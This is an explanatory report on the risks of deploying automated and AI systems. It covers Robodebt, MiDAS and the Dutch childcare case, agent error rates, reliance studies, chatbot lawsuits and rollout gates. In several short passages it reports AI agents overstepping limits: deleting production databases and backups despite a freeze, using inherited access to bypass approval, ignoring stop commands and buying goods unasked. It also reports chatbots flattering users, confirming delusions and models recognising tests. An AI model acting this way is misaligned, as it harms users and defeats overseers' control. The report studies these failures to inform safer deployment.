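These changes raised the failure rate as well as the harm probability. Officers had made enquiries that supplied the fortnightly figures needed for a correct calculation, as well as catching errors in finished calculations. They had also chosen the files most likely to contain a large overpayment, whereas Robodebt's planners extended the search to 866,857 mismatches, many of which probably involved small debts or none. Srivastava and Sah's assumption therefore fails here, and a deployer who expected automation to change only h would have underestimated the harm.

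### Why nobody stopped it sooner

By December 2016 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The department paused the online system in January 2017. It restarted the system after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in April that the system met legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that inquiry, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for ministers. The Commission cleared four other people.

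Tribunals also ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department treated each ruling as an isolated failure, correcting that person's debt but still using averaging for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The department stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in November 2019, after the government's chief legal adviser had found it unlawful.

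The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It paid another A$112 million in 2022 to settle a class action. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The Independent puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

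### Separating the bad method from the scale

Averaging would have been unfair even if it had been used on only one student. To see how much the missing checks and the volume added to the harm, suppose that averaging produces a wrong debt in half of all files, that recipients fail to correct 60% of these errors, and that officers would have missed only 5%. Suppose also that a method based on actual payslips would be wrong 2% of the time. These rates are hypothetical. The two volumes below come from the real scheme, although it did not keep up 20,000 notices a week for a whole year.

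| | Files a year | Wrong before checks | Errors nobody catches | Wrong debts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no officers, high volume | 1,040,000 | 50% | 60% | 312,000 |
| With the better method | 1,040,000 | 2% | 60% | 12,480 |
| With officers restored | 1,040,000 | 50% | 5% | 26,000 |
| With the old volume | 20,000 | 50% | 60% | 6,000 |

Either change alone prevents more than 90% of the wrong debts. The harm therefore can't be divided into a percentage due to scale and a percentage due to the method, because the two would add up to far more than 100%.

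The changes do differ in the risk they leave for each person still in the scheme. Returning to the old volume leaves the same 30% chance of receiving a wrong debt that is never corrected. The better method reduces that chance to 1.2%, and restoring the officers reduces it to 2.5%. A limit on volume would have limited the harm from Robodebt while someone found the problem, but it would not have made the scheme acceptable.

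Volume itself also caused some harm. The department designed the scheme to save on staff but had to bring in many temporary workers to answer enquiries. Even people who could prove they owed nothing had trouble reaching someone who would listen.

### MiDAS and the value of a human reviewer

Error rates for cases with and without a human reviewer are available for Michigan's MiDAS system, which judged unemployment claims from October 2013, but not for Robodebt. MiDAS looked for differences between claimants' and employers' reports. According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, it sent questionnaires to an online mailbox that people might have had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to respond. After a 30-day appeal period, it began to take money from wages and tax refunds. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the state recorded more than 26,000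 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a person accused of receiving $1,000 too much was billed $5,000 before interest.

An early review of 22,427 fraud cases that Michigan's unemployment agency had decided by computer alone found an error rate of 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). In the larger final review, officials reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, or about 44,000 in all (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

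In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85% therefore measures false accusations of fraud, and the share of people who owed nothing was much lower. The gap between 85% and 44% also does not show exactly how much investigators helped, because the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases.

Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for a process with a human check. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the main reason. When officials had reviewed about half of the cases that involved staff, 72% of the reversals came from averaging a person's wages over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Without those cases, officials would have reversed about 13% of the findings instead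 of 47.5%. A reviewer who works from the same misleading figure as the computer will often make the same mistake.

Appeals caught few of the errors. People appealed only 4,955 of about 67,700 cases, or 7%. The state stopped making computer-only fraud findings in August 2015 and later arranged to refund $20.8 million. A court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

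### When appeals fail: the Dutch childcare benefits case

In the Netherlands many parents did appeal, but for years it helped them little. The tax authority paid childcare allowances in advance and checked them afterwards. It chose which applications to examine using a self-learning risk model that treated foreign citizenship as one sign of possible fraud, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021).

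The model selected people, but officials and judges made the consequences severe. If a parent could not document part of the costs, the authority demanded the whole year's allowance back. A parent who had received €30,000 and could not account for €500 might have to repay all €30,000. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the authority appealed, and the highest administrative court upheld the authority's "all or nothing" reading of the law until October 2019. The appeal system therefore had its own source of correlated failure, because a thousand appeals on the same point to a court with a settled view amount to only one check.

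Parents also struggled to find out what they had done wrong. They could complain only through a call centre, and officials seem to have had instructions not to help them. The authority labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people malicious or grossly negligent, and 94% of those labels later proved unjustified, often because nobody had recorded a reason.

Correcting these errors has been slow. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report on the compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). About a third of them had failed a quick first assessment and qualified only after a fuller review. About 8,700 objections were still open. In June 2026 the NL Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the state had also wrongly compensated around 20,000 parents.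 Officials had assumed that their records of letters were incomplete, so they had decided to believe parents who said they had never received one.

### AI agents and compounding errors

Robodebt and MiDAS each made one kind of decision repeatedly, whereas an AI agent takes a series of different actions towards a goal, such as reading files, writing code and running commands. A person may check only the final result. If each step independently has a chance e of error, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, as with many queries to a chatbot.

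| Steps between checks | Chance of an error at 1% per step | Chance of an error at 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

If an agent becomes ten times as reliable at each step but works for ten times as many steps between checks, the chance that it makes a mistake before anyone looks stays about the same. Better agents therefore don't make a task safer if their users check proportionally less often.

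An early error can also spoil the work that follows, so frequent checks that miss some errors can limit the damage far better than one perfect check at the end. Suppose that an agent with a 1% error rate takes 100 steps, and that after an error every step is wrong until a check repairs it. With a single check at the end, an average of 37 steps are wrong. With a perfect check after every ten steps, the average is about five. If each of those checks misses one error in five, the average rises only to about seven, because later checks can catch what earlier ones missed.

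Now suppose that one step in 100, such as permanently deleting a file, can't be undone. Over 10,000 tasks, the agent would make about 3,700 irreversible mistakes with a single final check, and about 530 with a perfect check every ten steps. Real agents notice and fix some of their own errors, which lowers all these figures. But an agent that has misunderstood its task may make the same error at every step, and a reviewer who shares the misunderstanding won't catch it.

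The calculation depends on how much an agent does between checks, which outsiders can seldom observe. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that incident reports rarely record an agent's approval requirements or background work consistently. The cases they collected suggest that time alone is a poor measure. In one, people spent three weeks persuading an agent that ran a vending business to give goods away, until the business went broke. In another, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's live database in about nine seconds.

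### Agents that damaged live systems

A check can fail when it exists only as an instruction. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database after the founder had ordered a freeze on all changes. The founder reported afterwards that "it deleted our production database without permission". The agent had been told not to change anything, but it still had the technical ability to delete the data.

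In the same year, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it change a live system without the usual approval from two people. Wang and colleagues report that the change took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Going by the approval rule, Kiro would score 0.5 for decision authority on Srivastava and Sah's scale, but its actual access raised the score to 1. Deployers should therefore base the score on what the system can do, even if policy forbids it.

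Evidence about safety is also weakest for the agents with the most power. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less for those that change settings or act without approval. It proposes that each increase in autonomy should come with its own list of permitted tools, independent checks and requirements to reverse bad changes.

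### Lower autonomy changes failures without removing them

Putting a person at every step may not solve the problem in these cases. Wang and colleagues examined 695 documented incidents and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure, such as acting beyond the user's request or leaving no time to intervene. The user took part in each exchange in 453 incidents, and the agent took the lead in the other 242. All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups.

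An AI agent can act on a mistake before the user has a chance to reject it. When a student asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes, but she could see the result and reject it. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it went further and bought a dozen, spending about $31 of the journalist's money. Errors can also escape notice when people remain closely involved. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report with fabricated research and quotations, which nobody caught until after publication.

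Systems exceeded what users had asked for in about 38% of the incidents in each group. That doesn't prove that autonomy has no effect on the rate, because there is no figure for exposure. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the counts. Their evidence is better for showing that a kind of failure can occur than for showing how often it does.

This finding gives deployers a reason not to treat an approval step as proof of safety. More autonomy often makes a failure harder to see, stop or reverse, which raises h and s. Reducing autonomy helps only if the person at each step can recognise a mistake, and deployers still have to deal with p.

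### A checklist for human control

A deployer can ask four questions before giving a system more autonomy, and should test the answers in practice.

1. Who can stop the system? Someone needs both the authority and a control that works without the system's cooperation. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent kept deleting a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. At least one person with this power should have no stake in the project's success. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider an independent body to audit automated decisions, and that departments open their rules and algorithms to outside experts.
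2. How fast can they stop it? Add the time needed to notice a failure, decide what to do and halt the system, then multiply by the harm done per hour. At Robodebt's peak, every week of hesitation meant another 20,000 notices. If an action takes only seconds, no person can interrupt it, so the deployer has to block it in advance by limiting what the system can access.
3. Do reviewers have time to disagree? If each Robodebt notice had needed one hour of an officer's time, 20,000 a week would have required about 570 full-time officers. Someone who approves 200 agent actions an hour has 18 seconds for each. Reviewers also need evidence that the system did not supply, and permission to say no without missing a target. Because people tend to accept automated advice, the deployer should plant known errors and count how many the reviewers reject.
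4. Can errors be undone? Money is easier to return than deleted data, and neither refund nor backup gives people back the years they spent contesting a false debt. The Cursor agent deleted the backups along with the database, so backups belong where the agent can't reach them. Where a decision is open to appeal, the harmful step can wait for the outcome. The Royal Commission recommended that, unless the law expressly allows it, the government should not collect a debt while someone is disputing it.

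## Measuring how deeply users rely on a system

An organisation can assign trained reviewers to a system its own staff use, but with a consumer chatbot, usually only the user can catch a mistake in time. Users who rely on the chatbot more deeply tend to catch fewer mistakes. A deployer can measure how deeply users rely on a system by breaking reliance into six parts and identifying which term of the harm formula each part raises.

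| Part of reliance depth | How to measure it | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Uses per person per week, from the service's logs | u |
| Stakes | Share of uses that concern health, money, law or safety | s |
| Unchecked use | Share of wrong answers that users act on without checking | h |
| Loss of skill | Users' performance on the same task without the system | h |
| Lack of alternatives | Share of users who could not get the same help elsewhere in time | h, and the harm from an outage |
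| Emotional attachment | Questionnaires about dependence, and distress when the service is unavailable | u and h |

Small changes in several of the shares that multiply to give h can produce a large change in h. Suppose the health chatbot's users act on 20% of its wrong answers without looking anything up, they don't know enough to spot the error in 20% of those cases, and a pharmacist or doctor misses 25% of the errors that remain. Then h is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1%. If the three shares rise to 40%, 25% and 50%, h becomes 5%, the value assumed earlier for deeper reliance. A company that tracked only one of the shares would see it double at most, although h rose fivefold.

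The share of all answers that users accept is a poor measure of unchecked use. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time. One user accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, while another accepts 96% of answers at random. Both accept 96% of answers overall, but the first acts on 20% of the errors and the second on 96%. To tell them apart, a deployer can run a study with volunteers and plant errors in the answers, as in the pharmacist's queue.

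### Deep reliance in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of harmful reliance in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines people as "disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. The study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment rather than confirmed harm, because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values or what they did afterwards.

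The method had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.
3. Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowerment themselves but might make it more likely.
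4. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| | Share of conversations rated severe | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
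| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | The user hands moral judgement over to Claude |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |
| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | 1 in 300 | The user is in an acute crisis |
| Attachment (amplifying factor) | 1 in 1,200 | The user's sense of identity depends on Claude |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying factor) | 1 in 2,500 | The user cannot get through the day without Claude |
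| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | 1 in 3,900 | The user submits to Claude as a master or divine being |

Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The figures count conversations, so one person could account for many.

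The classifier's accuracy on severe cases is uncertain. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that a human rated none, mild or moderate. The screening step also lost slightly more than 10% of the conversations rated moderate or severe, which would make the published rates a little too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

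Signs that a distortion had actually happened were rarer. They appeared in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions, and the study found none for value judgements. The 0.048% includes moderate as well as severe cases, so dividing it by the severe rate alone (0.076%) would give a misleadingly high 63%. In Anthropic's chart, about 1 in 245 conversations had moderate potential for distorted beliefs. Dividing by moderate and severe cases together gives about 10% for beliefs and about 2% for actions.

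These percentages resemble h but measure something different. Users who come to regret a decision may never return to tell Claude, so the true shares are probably higher. But someone who adopts a false belief may not be harmed by it, and a deployer would have to follow users over time to find out how many were harmed.

### Dependence, vulnerability and user ratings

Sharma and colleagues found that the rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose at each step from none to severe, both for user dependence and for user vulnerability. All four amplifying factors were also associated with more signs of actual distortion, most strongly authority projection and attachment. Part of this pattern may come from the method, since the same model rated both the user's state and the distortion from the same transcript. A user who writes "I can't decide anything without you" could raise both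 ratings at once.

In about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependency, the user appeared to have no working support from other people. Most users had some support with gaps that Claude filled, and a smaller group had strong support but still relied heavily on Claude. Asking users whether they have friends or a doctor would therefore miss some people who depend on a chatbot.

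Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If people who first used a chatbot for code come to rely on it for advice about their marriages, the average failure rate rises even though the model is the same. Deeper reliance can therefore raise p as well as u, h and s.

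Users often took the lead. In the most common pattern of distorted beliefs, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did, and the user built a larger theory on the answer. Most of these conversations escalated. Conversations about value judgements and actions were usually steadier, with users returning to ask for another verdict or another message to send.

User satisfaction is a misleading measure of this kind of harm. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. They stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because the users still believed them. A deployer that widened access whenever ratings were good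 could give more people a system with the failures that users are least able to notice.

In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual distortion rose in the summer and then fell. A shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also increased within the riskiest topics. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the group who rate them may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users may send less feedback about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The rise began around the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, so the releases alone probably don't explain it.

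### Whether people catch wrong answers

A transcript shows what a chatbot wrote but seldom whether the user checked it. Experimenters can find out by deliberately giving people wrong answers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan received six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors who received only correct advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 percentage points. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so training alone did not protect them from the errors.

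The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better by themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) made that comparison with reasoning puzzles. They gave people a chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong on particular questions. In their first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. People therefore often accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have solved alone.

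Both experiments used far more errors than a good system makes in practice, which could bias the results in either direction. Participants who see several mistakes may become suspicious, whereas a user who has seen 500 correct answers in a row has little reason to check the next one. A more accurate model can therefore lower p and raise h. If p falls to a tenth and h doubles, expected harm still falls by 80%, but a developer who ignored the change in h would forecast a fall of 90%.

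### Whether people keep their skills

Users can catch an error only if they know enough to recognise it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors lose this ability after they start using AI. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible polyps (growths that can become cancer) on the video from inside the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648.

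The fall of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study was observational, and the clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

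The results with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same clinics had without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something else reduced detection in both groups. The study included only 19 doctors, all very experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have paid less attention because they had become used to the AI's highlights. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout would help separate these explanations.

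There is randomised evidence that AI can stop people from gaining a skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students had access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. A product's design can therefore affect how much skill its users keep, and a deployer can measure this by testing a sample of users without the system every few months.

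### Emotional reliance and heavy use

The most informative experiment on emotional reliance is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

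People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others. This held for every type of voice and conversation. However, the researchers did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The trial therefore supports treating heavy daily use as a warning sign, but doesn't show that cutting someone's use would make them less lonely.

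The factors the researchers randomised had less consistent effects. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to produce less emotional dependence, so banning personal topics would be a crude way to prevent dependence. A deployer could test whether heavy use itself does harm by randomly offering some users a daily limit or reminders to take a break, then comparing the groups months later.

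Averages from this trial are also a poor guide to the few people at greatest risk. Most participants used the chatbot only slightly more than the required five minutes. As discussed earlier, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment, so a random sample of 981 would include one or two such users.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Several families say that a chatbot took on a growing role in a relative's life and contributed to the relative's death. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a California student who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and interests such as music and Japanese comics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025). His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from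 confiding in them.

The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content (Fortune, 2025). The parents claim that OpenAI had technology that could block such conversations, and used it for copyrighted material but not for self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argues that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that predated his use of it by years, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context.

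The case is ongoing. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with 11 other lawsuits and paused them all until a judge could take charge. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that four more private lawsuits filed in October should join the group. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that month, alleging among other things that it used flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency.

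Other plaintiffs describe different aspects of deep reliance. The petition to group the cases alleges that ChatGPT fostered dependency through its memory of intimate details, humanlike empathy and constant availability, which could take the place of human relationships. In a high-stakes case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If that is true, the chatbot took the place of the medical care that could have caught its error.

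Like incident reports, lawsuits can't show how often such harm occurs, but they can show how a safeguard might fail. If the figures from both sides in the Raine case are right, the system repeatedly detected the danger and recommended help, but this didn't prevent the death. A safeguard that treats each message separately may give the same response to the first warning sign and the three-hundredth. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its own safeguards, which mainly work on single exchanges and can miss patterns that develop over time. A deployer should therefore count how many users keep showing signs of danger after a referral, as well as how many referrals the chatbot makes.

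### When the service disappears

Once people depend on a service, its absence can harm them too. Avižienis and colleagues define failure to include giving no answer as well as giving a wrong one. When a system gives no answer, a person with a good alternative loses a few minutes, but someone without one may lose much more.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and he later called the sudden removal a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but for a service of ChatGPT's size that is hundreds of thousands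 of people.

There were safety reasons to remove GPT-4o. Fortune reports that OpenAI described GPT-5 as less flattering and better at avoiding emotional reliance. Keeping GPT-4o would have prolonged its risks, but removing it distressed the people most attached to it. A deployer can reduce this conflict by measuring attachment before a model becomes popular, when few people would suffer from its removal. If many people already depend on the model, they need notice, a way to export their conversations and a way to get help from a person.

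An outage comes without notice. On 10 June 2025, a partial ChatGPT outage lasted more than ten hours. OpenAI traced it to a routine operating-system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. If a ten-hour outage stopped the health chatbot completely, the large release would lose about 6 million of its 100 million weekly uses. Suppose that one in 100,000 blocked questions is urgent, comes from someone with no other source of help, and leads to an injury. The outage would then cause about 60 injuries, compared with 100 from wrong answers in a normal week.

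With deeper reliance, users ask three times as many questions, so the same outage would block about 18 million questions. If users had also given up other sources of help, and one blocked question in 10,000 led to an injury, the outage would cause about 1,800 injuries, more than the 1,500 a week from wrong answers. These injury rates are invented, but they show why a deployer should find out what users would do without the service. It could ask them, or study what they do during short outages.

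A second chatbot may not be a reliable backup. When the internet company Cloudflare had an outage on 18 November 2025, both ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many users. For urgent health questions, a nurse phone line may be a better backup.

Losing access to an AI system does not hurt every user. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied programmers when Italy suddenly blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The ban came only months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people could have relied on it for long, so a similar interruption now might have larger effects.

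### When reliance is justified

Deep reliance can be harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. These people can still get where they want to go. Treating a doctor as an authority is also normal and often wise. Reliance is a problem when people get worse results with the system than they would with the alternative, counting the days when it fails or disappears.

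In colonoscopy, the evidence that AI helps is stronger than the evidence that it erodes skill. *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues, 2023) combined 21 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of patients with AI and 35.9% without it, a gain of 8.1 percentage points. A pessimistic reading of the Polish results would treat the whole six-point fall as a loss of skill. Even then, if AI still gave doctors the full 8.1-point gain over their original performance whenever it was on, it would increase detection overall when used in more than 6.0 ÷ (6.0 + 8.1), or 43%, of procedures. A clinic would therefore gain from relying on AI if it always had it, but lose if it had it only one day a week. Assuming the full gain is generous, because the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had before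 it arrived.

The puzzle experiment gives a similar threshold for accuracy. If a correct chatbot adds 25 points and a wrong one takes away 15, access helps on average when the chatbot is right more than 15 ÷ (15 + 25), or 37.5%, of the time. Most current systems easily exceed that on ordinary questions. But this calculation treats every error as equally harmful. If a wrong answer about a medicine does 100 times as much damage as a right answer does good, the chatbot has to be right more than 99% of the time.

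Experienced users may also learn where a system tends to fail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people who used Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Instead of routinely approving each step, they seem to have watched more closely for signs that something was wrong.

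The two groups may have differed in other ways. People who had bad experiences could have stopped using the tool, and experienced users may have given it harder tasks. Programmers also get quick feedback, because faulty code often fails when they run it. Someone who asks for health or relationship advice may never find out that the answer was wrong, so long experience could increase their confidence without improving their judgement. A deployer can test for this by giving new and experienced users the same mix of right and wrong answers. If experienced users accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, their trust has become better informed. If they accept more of both, h is rising with experience.

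## Choosing what a rollout gate should count

Measuring exposure and reliance prevents harm only if the results can hold back a release. A rollout gate is a condition that a system must meet before it gets more users, uses or autonomy. Companies and governments base these conditions on five quantities, which track different kinds of harm.

| What the gate counts | Harm it tracks | When it triggers | How a company could avoid it |
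|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Catastrophes that one user or the model itself could cause | When tests find the capability, ideally before release | Run weak tests |
| Training compute | The same catastrophes, indirectly | During training | Get the same ability from less training |
| Company revenue | None directly, because it measures who can afford precautions | After a year of high sales | Put the model in a smaller company |
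| Users | Total harm from ordinary failures and shared defects | After launch, once enough people have joined | Count users narrowly or split the service |
| Type of use | Failures with a high loss each | Before launch, if the company declares the use | Describe the product as something else |

The three versions of the health chatbot use the same model but cause 0.1, 100 and 1,500 injuries a week. A gate based on capability, compute or type of use would treat them all alike, since they all use that model to give health advice. A gate at one million users would separate the small release from the two large ones. But it would miss the harm added by deeper reliance, because both large releases have ten million users.

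### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a gate that depends on what a model can do, however many people use it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve AI developers and finds such thresholds to be a common element. Three companies' current thresholds show what they cover:

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development for a Critical one.
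- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. A model reaches the research threshold if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and loss of human control. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for some of these areas, to cover harm that is significant but not severe.

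The best argument for these thresholds is that a catastrophe may need only one user, or none. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A gate based on customer numbers would have counted no customers for that model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced preliminary evidence that Astra, another model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused some training for two weeks, tightened its research environments and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.

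Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a lot of judgement. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques for doing this. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research had become harder and more subjective than it would like. The judgement is harder still when a model recognises that it is being tested. The developer, which usually runs the tests and makes the final decision, also has a commercial reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

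Competition can also weaken the gate. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, although it promises to stay more protective than the rival. Google also considers what other public models can do. This is reasonable if an attacker could use the rival's model instead, but it means the least careful developer can lower other developers' standards.

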